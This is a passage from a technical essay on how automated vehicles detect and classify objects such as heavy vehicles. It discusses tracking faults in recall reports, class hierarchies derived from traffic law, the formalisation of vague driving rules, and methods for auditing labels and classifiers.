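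A track can also disappear when the object is hard to see. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car then began to move, but didn't touch the rider. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that its cars could start moving when they no longer detected a person lying right next to them. This was a tracking fault. A car that has just detected somebody nearby shouldn't treat the space as empty only because the detection has stopped, whatever class it assigned to them.

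In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's traffic directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) gives only Waymo's summary, which doesn't explain exactly what information the software lost. If it discarded the officer's instruction when he was hidden, it needed to store that instruction as well as his position.

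### Finding obstacles without naming them

A second group of methods detects obstacles without classifying them. The simplest removes the laser points on the road surface, groups the remaining points into clusters, and treats any sufficiently large cluster in the planned path as an obstacle. This can catch objects that a detector misses altogether, like those that went undetected at every threshold in Taylor and colleagues' tests.

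An occupancy grid divides the area around the car into small cells, perhaps 20 centimetres wide, and estimates the probability that each one contains something. If each cell starts at 50%, its odds after several readings are

odds = Π_i p_i / (1 − p_i)

where *p_i* is the probability of occupancy that reading *i* suggests by itself. Say that a laser reflection from a cell suggests 0.7 and a beam passing through it suggests 0.4. Four reflections in a row give odds of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. The grid reaches this figure for a person, a bicycle or a fallen ladder alike. By comparing successive grids, software can also estimate how groups of occupied cells are moving.

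Thin objects are harder to detect. If a chain across a driveway reflects only one beam in four, the odds that its cell is occupied are (0.7/0.3) × (0.4/0.6)³, or 0.69, a probability of 41%. The grid would show the cell as probably empty, even though one reflection was real. Engineers can lower the threshold for treating a cell as an obstacle, but then spray and dust will produce more false obstacles.

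NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions in which Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused injuries. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected the objects or responded to them, so the fault may have been in shape recognition, behaviour or both.

Unknown-object detection works inside the classifier instead. Its purpose is to find objects that don't belong to any class on the list, and the class scores alone are not enough for this. Imagine a classifier with only two classes, "car" and "truck". A large van strongly resembles both and gets logits of 5 and 5. A mattress on the road resembles neither and gets 0 and 0. Softmax turns both pairs into 0.5 and 0.5, because it depends only on the difference between logits. One remedy is to look at their overall level:

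E = ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

*E* is 5.7 for the van and 0.7 for the mattress, so the software can label objects with a low *E* as unknown. It can then treat a borderline vehicle as a vehicle and reserve its more general precautions for objects like the mattress. But the network was not explicitly trained to give mattresses low logits, and it may give an unfamiliar object a high one by accident. Engineers can test for this by leaving a class such as articulated buses out of the training data, then counting how many of those buses the software labels as unknown and how many familiar vehicles it wrongly labels the same way.

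### The cost of false braking

Even a good detector of unknown objects will produce mostly false alarms if unknown objects are rare. Suppose one object in 1,000 fits none of the classifier's classes, and the detector finds 90% of these but also marks 2% of ordinary objects as unknown. Among 1,000 objects, it will on average mark 0.9 correctly and about 20 wrongly. Only about 4% of its alarms are real, and a car that braked hard at every alarm would endanger the vehicles behind it.

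Unnecessary braking has injured people. NHTSA investigated sudden stops by Zoox's cars and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users such as cyclists or motorcyclists. According to NHTSA, the cars could brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. In some cases the software had wrongly predicted a collision, so the fault was partly in prediction and partly in behaviour. Zoox corrected it with an update to 258 vehicles.

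Uber's one-second delay was a much worse solution to this same problem because it withheld braking when the danger was greatest. After removing the delay, Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, stopping for an object two seconds ahead requires braking at about 2.8 m/s². At 45 mph it requires about 5 m/s², so a false alarm would cause a much harsher stop.

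As a cautious default, a car should start slowing early and gently for an unknown object. One approach is to assume that the object may move in any direction at up to a certain speed. An object 6 metres from the car's path that might move at 2 m/s could reach the path in three seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 60 metres. Applying this assumption to every bin and bush beside the road would make the car drive very slowly. Where the tracker has a reliable velocity for an object, it makes more sense to use that and keep the wider assumption for objects that have only just appeared.

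In the Tempe crash, braking at 2 m/s² from five seconds before impact would have been enough to avoid the collision, and that is ordinary braking for a traffic light. A car shouldn't stop for every object two lanes away, but this one could have started to slow while its classifier was switching between "vehicle" and "other". Repeated reclassification is evidence that the software hasn't reliably identified the object, and it can be detected from output the classifier already produces.

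A default that slows the car also needs a rule for when to stop, because slowing down is not always enough. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could slow down but fail to stop after detecting a flooded lane on a fast road. The fault was in the cars' behaviour, since the software had detected the hazard.

### Could a car do without classes?

Classes are largely unnecessary for avoiding an imminent collision if an occupancy grid can detect anything solid and a tracker can measure its speed. A car can brake for a large object ahead without classifying it as a van or a truck. At Tempe, the software would probably have done better to rely on the observed movement than on its changing labels.

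A car can't avoid everything that reflects a laser beam, so it has to distinguish a plastic bag from a concrete block. Waymo's cars did this partly with a "damage score". In May 2024, one of them hit a wooden utility pole in an alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for such a collision, which include the software giving the pole a low damage score and the map having no hard road edge around it. The score was too low, and the car planned its path accordingly. A damage score avoids naming the object but still has to separate harmful objects from harmless ones, so it has the same problem of where to put the boundary.

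A space can be free of obstacles but closed to traffic. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into motorway lanes that were closed for construction. An occupancy grid would correctly show the gap between two cones as free space. To stay out, the software has to recognise that the cones mark a closure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed these events to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Its remedy improved how the software recognises construction zones and prioritises hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

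Classes also help predict movements that have not started yet. A person standing at the kerb and a lamp post are both stationary, but only the person might step into the road. A bus at its stop is likely to pull out, while an empty parked van probably isn't. For heavy vehicles, the useful distinctions are often physical, such as whether the vehicle bends and how widely its rear swings. A detector could report these directly without deciding whether a pickup towing a trailer counts as "heavy".

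Traffic rules depend more directly on classes. Drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash, but not for a city bus, and a grid of occupied cells can't distinguish the two if they have the same size, position and speed.

In both the Tempe and Cruise crashes, an assumption about how a type of object moves outweighed evidence of how this one was moving. Herzberg was walking across the lane, but the software predicted the path of a cyclist riding along it. In the Cruise crash, the software predicted that the hidden front of an articulated bus would keep going, although the bus was slowing. The crashes suggest that a safer design would let the class add possible movements to the ones that the measurements support, but not remove any of them. The planner would then leave enough room both for the bus to continue into the lane and for the rear section directly ahead to brake.

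## Can the classes be derived from the rules of the road?

School buses need their own class in the United States because other drivers have a special duty to stop for them. Engineers could try to derive all their classes by listing a driver's legal duties and putting objects in separate classes only where the duties toward them differ. Mori and colleagues developed such a method and applied it to the German traffic code. The method gives a good reason for a class such as "bus" but little reason for "heavy vehicle", because most rules about mass apply only to the people who build, own or drive such vehicles.

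### From duties to classes

A behavioural requirement is something the automated vehicle must do or avoid with respect to an object, such as yielding to it. Mori and colleagues turn these requirements into classes in four steps:

1. They list every requirement in the code that applies to the automated car, together with the objects it concerns. At a pedestrian crossing, for instance, the car must let pedestrians cross the carriageway. It has to yield to the pedestrians but only has to perceive the carriageway. The list also includes implicit duties, such as avoiding collisions with harmful objects.
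2. They extend the requirements for a general category to everything in it. A bus is a vehicle, so every duty towards vehicles is also a duty towards buses. These groupings come from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations.
3. They merge objects that have identical requirements into one class.
4. They arrange the classes in a tree, with objects that have no requirements at the root. Each new class goes under an existing class whose requirements it shares and adds to, as far down the branch as possible.

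Suppose the car has only four possible duties: avoiding collisions (A), keeping a safe distance behind something (D), a special duty towards buses (B) and yielding at crossings (Y). A wall and a tree both get {A}, so they merge into one class. A van and a lorry both get {A, D}, so they merge into another. A bus gets {A, D, B} and goes under the class of vans and lorries. A pedestrian gets {A, Y} and goes directly under the class of walls and trees. This placement looks odd because the hierarchy sorts objects by what the car must do about them, regardless of what they look like.

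When a class fits under two branches, a rule based on the German catalogue of traffic penalties determines its parent. As written, the rule appears to pick the parent that lacks the requirements with the harshest penalty. This seems backwards for a planner that falls back on the parent class when the exact class is uncertain, because the fallback would leave out the most serious duty.

After the legal stage, Mori and colleagues split some classes for collision safety. They separate vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, from other vehicles, and obstacles likely to injure someone from those likely to cause only damage. They also separate objects that may move erratically, such as animals. In a final stage, they add classes that people can name and classifiers can recognise, taken from the traffic code and driving datasets. A wall and a tree can then have separate labels, even though the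 car has the same duties towards both.

The legal stage produced 39 categories on seven levels, including one for objects that no regulation covers. About half are for things the car cannot collide with, such as locations. Collision safety added six categories and an eighth level. The perceptual stage added 55 categories from the traffic code, five from detection datasets and 20 from datasets that label individual pixels or points. These add up to 45 legal and safety categories and 80 perceptual ones, but Mori and colleagues report 49 and 100 without explaining the difference.

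They found limited agreement between their categories and those of existing datasets. By either count, they have more perceptual categories than the 66 in Mapillary Vistas, the most detailed driving dataset they considered. Some legal categories are places, which a box detector cannot supply because annotators cannot draw a box around them as they would a car. This matters more than the larger number of categories, which doesn't by itself show that the datasets lack anything important.

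The tree also helps show which mistakes matter. If a car mistakes a van for a lorry in the simplified example, its duties stay the same. Mistakes between legal classes usually lead it to break a rule. Mori and colleagues looked for exceptions, where treating an object as a more demanding class would only make the car stricter than necessary. They found four candidates but rejected those involving motorways or built-up areas, because confusing these could make the car drive at a dangerously wrong speed. This left only two that could pass as conservative estimates.

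Mori and colleagues derived these results from a single legal text, which they chose arbitrarily, and they don't know how similar a tree derived from another country's code would be. They also didn't test the classes in a driving system. The method ignores relations between objects and attributes that change over time, such as whether a light is flashing. It would therefore produce a class for school buses if applied to American law, but would not record when the car has to stop for one.

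### Does another car need to know that a vehicle is heavy?

Applying the method to "heavy vehicle" requires asking who must act on each rule. The table takes rules from several countries, most of them mentioned in earlier sections, and does not cover any traffic code completely.

| Rule | What it depends on | Who must act | What another car must recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limiter set to 90 km/h (EU) | Rated mass and purpose | Manufacturer and operator | Nothing |
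| Road charges for heavy-duty vehicles (EU) | Rated mass | Operator | Nothing |
| Class B licence (Pennsylvania) | Actual or rated weight | The vehicle's driver | Nothing |
| Mass limits (Australia) | Actual load | The vehicle's driver | Nothing |
| Further restrictions above two tonnes (Germany) | Mass | The vehicle's driver | Nothing |
| Stopping for a school bus (US) | Vehicle type and lights | Other drivers | A school bus and its lights |
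| Keeping a safe distance (Germany) | A vehicle ahead | The driver behind | A vehicle |

None of the rules about mass requires anything of other drivers, probably because a driver could hardly follow a rule that depended on another vehicle's rated mass. Rules that require something of other drivers tend to depend on visible features, such as the lights on a school bus.

On this evidence, the two panel vans and the pickup belong in the same legal class. The articulated bus may need its own class, because "bus" is one of the categories in the German tree. A lorry would be in the same class as the vans unless a traffic code gave other drivers a special duty towards lorries.

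The answer changes if the automated vehicle is itself heavy. Mori and colleagues assume a car of less than two tonnes because further restrictions apply above that weight. An automated lorry would have different duties, so it might need a different tree. It would not need a classifier to determine its own rated mass, which its manufacturer could store.

Rules that apply to another driver can still help a car predict what that driver will do. If a lorry has a working speed limiter, the car can expect it not to overtake at 110 km/h on a level road. But the reason for classifying the lorry is then prediction rather than a duty, and measuring its speed may work just as well.

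Collision safety is a better reason for a "heavy vehicle" class, since a crash with a loaded lorry is likely to be worse for a car's passengers than a crash with a hatchback. Mori and colleagues don't divide vehicles by mass in their safety stage, but a team could do so using the same criterion. It would then have to choose the boundary from crash data or physics, and might find no reason to set it at the 3.5 tonnes used for type-approval.

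Legal duties matter more when classifying a person pushing a bicycle. The German rule on crossings mentions pedestrians, so a car's software has to determine whether this person counts as one, unless it treats pedestrians and cyclists alike at crossings, as Autoware does.

### How far is a safe distance?

Deriving classes from duties leaves the duties themselves vague. The German traffic code requires drivers to keep enough distance, generally, to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. Software has to turn this into a number. If both vehicles travel at speed *v*, a simple estimate of the distance is

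d = v × t + v² / (2a_own) − v² / (2a_ahead)

Here *t* is the reaction time of the vehicle behind, and *a_own* and *a_ahead* are the braking rates of the two vehicles. The table assumes a speed of 100 km/h and a reaction time of one second. "Strong" brakes slow a vehicle at 8 m/s² and "weak" ones at 6 m/s². For comparison, the table also gives the two-second gap that many learner drivers are taught and the fixed distances in China's motorway rules, which Yu, Zhao and colleagues translated into code in *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022).

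| Basis for the distance | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| Calculation, strong brakes on both vehicles | 28 m |
| Calculation, weak brakes on the vehicle ahead | 12 m |
| Calculation, weak brakes on the vehicle behind | 44 m |
| Two-second rule of thumb | 56 m |
| Chinese motorway rules | 50 m, or 100 m at higher speeds |

An automated car is safer if it assumes that every vehicle ahead has strong brakes, and it then needs no class for heavy vehicles. If it instead kept a shorter distance behind lorries, on the assumption that they brake less sharply than cars, it would follow 16 metres too closely when it mistook a car for a lorry. An automated lorry with weak brakes has to keep a longer distance to allow for them.

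Even fixed distances need interpretation. In the English translation, the Chinese rule requires a distance of at least 100 metres at speeds above 100 km/h. Below 100 km/h, drivers may shorten the distance "appropriately", but never to less than 50 metres. Yu and colleagues' code omits "appropriately" and accepts any distance over 50 metres at these lower speeds. The translated rule also doesn't cover exactly 100 km/h, which the code groups with the lower speeds.

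Engineers at the German Aerospace Center took a more cautious approach to the German rule. Working with lawyers, they wrote one version that detects when a car certainly complies and another that detects when it certainly breaks the rule (Westhofen and others, in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022).

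The two versions differ in how they interpret "generally". A car certainly complies if it keeps enough distance whenever it isn't in a convoy. It certainly breaks the rule if it follows too closely outside a convoy at more than 10 m/s, a limit that somebody still had to choose. A car that follows one of the vans too closely at 8 m/s outside a convoy meets neither condition, so the software leaves the case open.

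Westhofen and colleagues identified more than 160 German rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them, but only 62% of those completely. The rest depended on terms they could define only partly or not at all. They could only partly define even "enough distance", because stopping distance depends on the weather, road surface and tyres. They tested 26 of the rules in simulated traffic. These results suggest that engineers can write much of a traffic code as software, but a substantial part will need further judgement.

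A formal rule can also measure by how much a car meets or breaks it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes signal temporal logic, which can give a rule a number instead of only "true" or "false". If the required distance is 50 metres and the actual distance is 48, the result might be −2. This lets a planner distinguish a small breach from a large one, but someone still has to set the required distance.

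### Thresholds from human driving

Where the law gives no number, researchers can look at what drivers do. Under one Chinese rule, a vehicle changing lanes must not affect vehicles driving normally in the other lane. To decide what counts as affecting them, Yu and colleagues examined recordings of congested Chinese motorways. They selected lane changes where another vehicle was within 30 metres behind in the target lane, then compared the gap between the vehicles with how hard the rear one slowed down.

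Most drivers who changed lanes did so 14 to 20 metres ahead of the vehicle behind. Of the vehicles behind that slowed at those distances, most did so by less than 0.35 m/s². Yu and colleagues treated such slight slowing as ordinary caution and set the minimum distance at 14 metres. They also required at least 2.3 seconds before a possible collision and allowed six seconds for crossing the lane line, because 99.92% of lane changes took less time.

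These thresholds are easy to inspect and reproduce, but they describe drivers in one kind of traffic. In a traffic jam, 14 metres may be ample, but a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h covers that distance in half a second. The formula for the minimum distance also does not include the class of the vehicle behind, so it allows the same 14 metres in front of a hatchback and a loaded lorry. If the lorry has weaker brakes, recognising heavy vehicles could help here, even though the rule mentions only "motor vehicles".

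Common behaviour can also be illegal. In the same recordings, one vehicle travelled at about 70 km/h only 8 metres behind another, although the law required at least 50 metres. Yu and colleagues found many such violations and attributed them to congestion. A team that also fitted this threshold to the recordings would have replaced the legal limit with the habits of drivers who broke it. Driving data can help interpret a vague word, but someone has to decide first which drivers are good examples.

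### Exceptions and court rulings

The text of the law doesn't always list the exceptions to traffic rules. In Germany, a driver must not cross a solid line. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, another paper in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, examined what the courts have added to this rule. Legal experts collected 173 court decisions about the line and found 35 that stated a legal norm. From these they extracted 21 rules, although their later evaluation mentions 16.

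One rule allows a driver to cross the line to pass a parked vehicle if this endangers nobody. A court confirmed this in 1960 but said that a momentary obstacle is not a sufficient reason to cross. An automated car programmed with only the written rule could wait behind a parked van indefinitely. To apply the exception, the car has to distinguish a parked van from one that has stopped briefly, but it doesn't have to determine whether the van is heavy.

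Ordinary logic handles exceptions badly, because "never cross the line" and "cross the line here" contradict each other. Defeasible logic allows a stronger rule to override a weaker one. Bhuiyan and other researchers, writing in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, applied it to overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia, where people drive on the left. A shortened version of one rule looks like this:

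- Rule 1: a driver must not overtake on the left.
- Rule 2: if the other vehicle is stationary and the driver can pass it safely, the driver may overtake on the left.
- Priority: rule 2 overrides rule 1.

The software applies rule 1 until it has evidence for both conditions in rule 2. Programmers can add exceptions without rewriting the original rule. But the logic doesn't define "safely", so another part of the software has to decide whether a particular gap is safe.

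To test their system, Bhuiyan and colleagues asked ordinary drivers and experts to judge whether 40 overtaking manoeuvres were legal. The participants agreed with the software 84% of the time in clear cases and 59% of the time in borderline cases, where values were close to the software's thresholds. The researchers take the lower agreement as a sign that these cases really were borderline. It may be, but agreement would also be low if people had a clear threshold in a different place. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to check whether the participants also disagreed with one another.

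Sometimes a car can't obey every rule at once. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank rules so that a car can break a less important one to obey a more important one, for example by crossing a line to avoid a collision. People can inspect a rulebook's ranking, but they still have to agree on it.

### Tracing a behaviour back to a rule

When there are hundreds of terms and exceptions, developers can easily lose track of why a car behaves as it does. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with an ontology, a formal record of concepts and the relations between them. The ontology links each manoeuvre the car may perform to the conditions for it and to the source that justifies it, such as a section of the traffic code.

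One example is a pedestrian who wants to cross the road near a marked crossing but outside the markings. Developers might assume that an adult would wait for the car to pass. A child might walk into the road, wrongly believing that cars have to stop. A reviewer can notice that the developers' assumption fails for children and ask what the car should do, but only if the developers have recorded it rather than just building the resulting behaviour into the planner.

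The same kind of record could link a dataset's classes to the law. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of an engineer who trains a detector only on vehicles with road wheels, while a lawyer takes "vehicle" to include trains and trams. In tests, the car then keeps too little distance from rail vehicles. A record of how the legal term relates to the training labels would help the team find the cause. For a "heavy vehicle" class, the record should state which behaviour depends on the class and why. If nobody can supply that information, the class probably isn't needed.

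### Fixing terms that lawmakers left open

A serious objection is that vagueness in a law may be deliberate. Lawmakers use words such as "generally" because they can't foresee every exception, and they rely on courts to deal with new cases. If a company replaces such a word with a number, its cars will apply that number in situations that neither the company nor the lawmakers considered. The objection is stronger for software than for people because one poor threshold can affect thousands of cars before any court examines it.

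A car has to keep some distance, so its software must contain or calculate one. This doesn't mean that code replaces the law. A human driver also chooses a distance without settling what the law means, and the company's number is likewise only its own interpretation, which a court can still reject. But that doesn't make a poorly chosen number any safer.

Engineers can also preserve some of a rule's openness by writing two versions of it, as Westhofen and colleagues do. The car can then aim for behaviour that certainly complies, and lawyers can examine the cases that fall between the two versions. However, such a car may drive more cautiously than the law requires. On a busy motorway, for example, other drivers may move into the large gap it leaves, and it then has to slow down to restore the distance.

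Another approach leaves the final judgement on possible violations until after the event. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) formalised the rules for junctions in the UK Highway Code, which distinguishes legal duties, marked "MUST", from advice about what a good driver should do. In their simulation, monitoring programs record possible violations, and a separate stage determines whether each one should be penalised or falls under an exception. The car still needs a fixed rule to follow while driving.

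Lu and other researchers, also in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, argue that new technology can make legal categories unstable. They therefore propose software that advises engineers as a company lawyer would, by setting out several possible interpretations and the arguments for each, rather than giving one correct answer as a judge would. This would be useful while a company is designing a car and can still compare several thresholds, but much less useful in a car that has a second to decide whether to change lanes.

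These replies justify using a threshold in a car if the company records its reasons and can change the number when a court or new evidence contradicts it, but they don't justify treating the threshold as the meaning of the law. Uniform software may also affect how the law develops. If every automated car keeps the same cautious distance, fewer disputed cases will reach the courts, and a number engineers chose for convenience could become the accepted standard without any judge considering it.

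## How can the boundary be tested and audited?

A company that has recorded its reasons for a boundary still has to check that its cars apply the boundary, which takes three separate audits. In a definition audit, a reviewer checks whether the class suits the decisions that depend on it. In a label audit, the reviewer checks whether annotators followed the definition, and in a model audit, whether the classifier reproduces their labels.

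Any one of these can miss a serious fault. Suppose a team wants its cars to leave extra room around vehicles that need a lot of space to turn, and defines "heavy vehicle" as any single vehicle longer than 6 metres.

- Under this definition, the pickup and its trailer are two short vehicles, although together they are 11 metres long. A label audit alone would miss this, because the annotators can follow the definition perfectly.
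- Annotators who see vans mostly from behind overestimate their length and label many 5.9-metre vans "heavy". A model audit alone would miss this if the same annotators also labelled the test data, because the classifier would match their mistakes.
- The classifier labels articulated buses as cars at night because it had few night-time examples to learn from. A definition audit alone would miss this, because the reviewer never runs the classifier.

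### Auditing the definition

The reviewer lists every decision that uses the class, then works out how the car would respond to each of a set of clear and borderline vehicles. If the class makes the car respond wrongly to the pickup and trailer, the definition needs changing, even if people apply it well.

Definitions can also fail when a team uses them in another country. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and sorted the labelling faults the experts described into 18 types. A head of research at one supplier recalled a taxonomy from the United States that had no class for trams. Annotators using it in a European city would have to leave trams out or put them in the wrong class.

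Several interviewees said that a carmaker's requirements may pass through several companies before they reach the annotators, and that the resulting instructions can be incomplete or altered. An auditor should therefore compare the labels with both the original definition and the instructions the annotators received. Annotators also often don't know what the labels are for, and according to one interviewee, they say they could do better work if they did. For example, an annotator who knows that a class determines how much room the car leaves in turns has a reason to ask how to label trailers.

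Longer instructions don't always help. One annotation expert complained about 140-page guidelines. The interviews show which faults experts have met but include no error rates, so they can't show how often a van gets the wrong class.

### Relabelling a sample

The basic label audit is to have a second person relabel some of the objects without seeing the original labels or any machine suggestions. Models now draft many labels for people to correct. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), one kind of tool reduces manual work by up to 36%. But one expert whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed said that annotators had trusted such tools too much and approved their labels without really checking them. If two annotators approve the same wrong suggestion, their labels will agree and the audit will miss the error.

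Say that annotators A and B each label 200 vehicles, with these results:

| | B: truck | B: car |
|---|---|---|
| A: truck | 10 | 10 |
| A: car | 10 | 170 |

They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. But most of the vehicles are cars, so two people who guessed "car" most of the time would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator labeled 10% of the vehicles "truck" and 90% "car", so *p_e* = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

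If half the vehicles had been trucks and the annotators had still agreed on 90%, *p_e* would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8. Kappa is therefore not a percentage of agreement, though it is easily mistaken for one. Saeeda and colleagues report a kappa of 0.8 for their sorting of interview passages and equate it with 80% agreement, but the two would match only if chance agreement were zero.

Kappa also doesn't show where the annotators disagree. In the table, B confirmed only half of the vehicles that A called trucks, and an auditor should report that figure next to kappa. Kappa doesn't detect shared mistakes either. If both annotators call every courier van a truck, contrary to the instructions, they agree perfectly. Someone who knows the definition well therefore has to settle the disagreements and check some of the cases where the annotators agreed.

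The sample size also affects how precisely an audit can estimate the error rate. If an auditor checks 50 vans and finds 5 wrong labels, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. With 500 vans and 50 wrong labels, the range narrows to about 8% to 13%. A random sample of all objects would contain few vans, so it makes sense to draw extra vans from near the boundary.

### Searching for label errors

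Checking every label by hand is too expensive for a large dataset, but engineers can use a model to choose which labels to review. They commonly divide the data into five parts, train a model on four and use it to score the fifth. They repeat this with a new model for each part, so no model scores an object it was trained on. They then sort the objects by loss and review those with the highest values. If an annotator labelled a hatchback "truck" and the model gives "truck" a score of 0.02, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, which puts the hatchback near the top of the list.

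*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a model trained to find errors that the researchers had deliberately added to correct labels. This method outperformed earlier ones on simulated and real errors. The researchers also published corrected labels for Cityscapes, a dataset of street images, so that others could test their own methods.

Both approaches are better at finding isolated mistakes than mistakes most annotators share. If annotators labelled nearly all 5.9-metre vans "heavy" by mistake, a model trained on those labels would learn the same mistake and assign the wrong labels a low loss. The few correctly labelled vans would then be flagged as suspected errors, and changing their labels to "heavy" would make the dataset worse. Training on simulated errors helps only if the simulation includes such shared mistakes.

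Some of the objects on the list will be borderline cases rather than errors. If the definition doesn't settle whether a particular van is a truck, changing its label doesn't correct anything. Besides keeping or changing the label, the reviewer needs the option to send the case back to whoever writes the definition.

### Breaking down the model's mistakes

A confusion matrix is a table that shows how often a classifier gives each label to objects of each class. It separates mistakes that an overall accuracy figure combines, such as calling a truck a car and calling a car a truck. It can still hide where the mistakes happen. This invented example takes 500 trucks from a test set and divides them by distance and light:

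| Trucks in the test set | Labelled "truck" | Labelled "car" | Not detected | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 m, day (300) | 291 | 6 | 3 | 97% |
| Up to 50 m, night (60) | 54 | 4 | 2 | 90% |
| Over 50 m, day (120) | 96 | 18 | 6 | 80% |
| Over 50 m, night (20) | 9 | 7 | 4 | 45% |
| All (500) | 450 | 35 | 15 | 90% |

The overall figure of 90% mostly reflects nearby trucks in daylight. The same classifier would do much worse for a fleet that delivers at night on fast roads.

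The auditor can divide the trucks by weather and size in the same way. Dividing by size is the most useful for finding the boundary, because mistakes should be most common among trucks just above and below it. The auditor must measure the trucks' lengths rather than infer them from the class labels, because the labels are what the audit is checking.

Results from small groups are imprecise. With only 20 distant trucks at night, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%. An auditor who examines many groups will also find some that look bad by chance. It is better to choose the important groups in advance and collect more examples of them.

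### A benchmark with unusual vehicles

*Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents VLADBench, an audit for general models that accept images and text. It has 12,000 questions in 29 tasks, with images and video from 12 public datasets. Five people wrote the annotations and two researchers checked them. Most questions are multiple-choice, with four to ten similar answer options. The best model scored 58.0 out of 100 overall.

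One task has 223 questions about unusual-looking cars, trucks, buses, construction vehicles and sanitation vehicles. The table gives some of the scores.

| Model | Score on vehicle recognition |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.8 |
| InternVL2-4B | 61.3 |
| The same, after training on driving questions | 74.1 |
| DriveMM, a driving model | 74.9 |
| InternVL2-76B | 75.0 |

For most tasks, 20% of each score depends on whether the model answered in the required format and 80% on whether it was right. A model that always followed the format and scored 58.8 would therefore be right about 48% of the time, though this is approximate because some recognition questions also ask for an object's position. With 223 questions, chance could move a score by about five points either way. The gap between 59 and 75 is too large to dismiss as chance, but the differences among the top three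 models mean little.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The training result is more likely to hold. A small model trained specifically for driving did about as well as one nearly twenty times its size, which suggests that much of the difficulty was knowing this particular set of vehicles and class names.

VLADBench doesn't test whether its categories are good. A refuse lorry is both a truck and a sanitation vehicle, but a model that chooses "truck" is marked wrong if the answer key lists "sanitation vehicle". The benchmark also has no class for vans, so a company considering such a model would have to write its own questions about the vans its cars encounter, using its own definition of a van.

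### Stretching a van in small steps

Test sets contain the vehicles that happened to drive past, so few of them may be near the boundary. A simulator can supply more with a graded series, which is a set of vehicles that differ in only one feature. The test below is an illustration with invented results.

An engineer takes a simulated panel van and lengthens it from 5 to 8 metres in 10-centimetre steps, which gives 31 vans. She runs the classifier on each one and records the label and the class scores. She then repeats the series from other angles and under different lighting.

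| View | Lengths at which the label changes |
|---|---|
| Side, daylight | "Truck" from 6.4 m |
| Side, dusk | "Truck" from 6.5 m |
| Rear, daylight | "Truck" from 7.3 m |
| Rear, night | "Truck" from 6.2 m, "car" from 6.8 m, "truck" again from 7.5 m |

The small difference between daylight and dusk is probably harmless. The difference between the side and rear views is a problem, because the classifier would relabel a 6.8-metre van from "car" to "truck" as the automated car pulled out to overtake it. The night-time result is worse still, because lengthening the van can change its label from "truck" back to "car".

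The engineer could find a change with fewer images by testing the middle of the range and halving the range each time. This takes about five images instead of 31, but it finds only one change, so at night it would miss the other two.

Whether a label change is a fault depends on the definition of the category. SemanticKITTI counts a one-piece van as a car, so a classifier that follows this rule should keep the same label as the van gets longer but change it when the engineer opens a gap behind the cab. Changing the height as well as the length shows whether the two features interact, for example whether a high roof makes the label change at a shorter length. As a control, the engineer can change only the simulated mass. If the images stay the same, any change in the label would mean that the test itself is faulty.

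A stretched van may look unlike any real vehicle, and simulated images differ from real ones. Manufacturers often sell the same van in several lengths, so the engineer can photograph a few of them and compare the results with those from the simulated images.

A graded series tests only the steps the engineer chose. Manas and colleagues describe an alternative, interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on how far an output can move for every input within a small range. If these limits show that the truck score stays above the car score, no change within that range can alter the label. The limits are approximate, so a failed check doesn't prove that the label would change. No classifier can pass the check for every van, since the label has to change somewhere. Engineers can reasonably require stable labels for clear cases and a single change in a sensible place for the rest.

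### Finding out which features matter

A graded series shows where the label changes but not always why. An attribution map gives each pixel or laser point a number for how much it influences a class score. The simplest way to make one is to cover part of the image and measure how the score changes. Suppose a delivery van has a truck score of 0.80. Covering the rear doors lowers it to 0.75, but covering the courier's logo lowers it to 0.30. The classifier apparently uses the logo to recognise trucks. It could easily learn to do this from a dataset like Argoverse 2, which includes common delivery vehicles in its truck class.

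Attribution maps can mislead in several ways:

- Covering part of an image creates a picture unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange.
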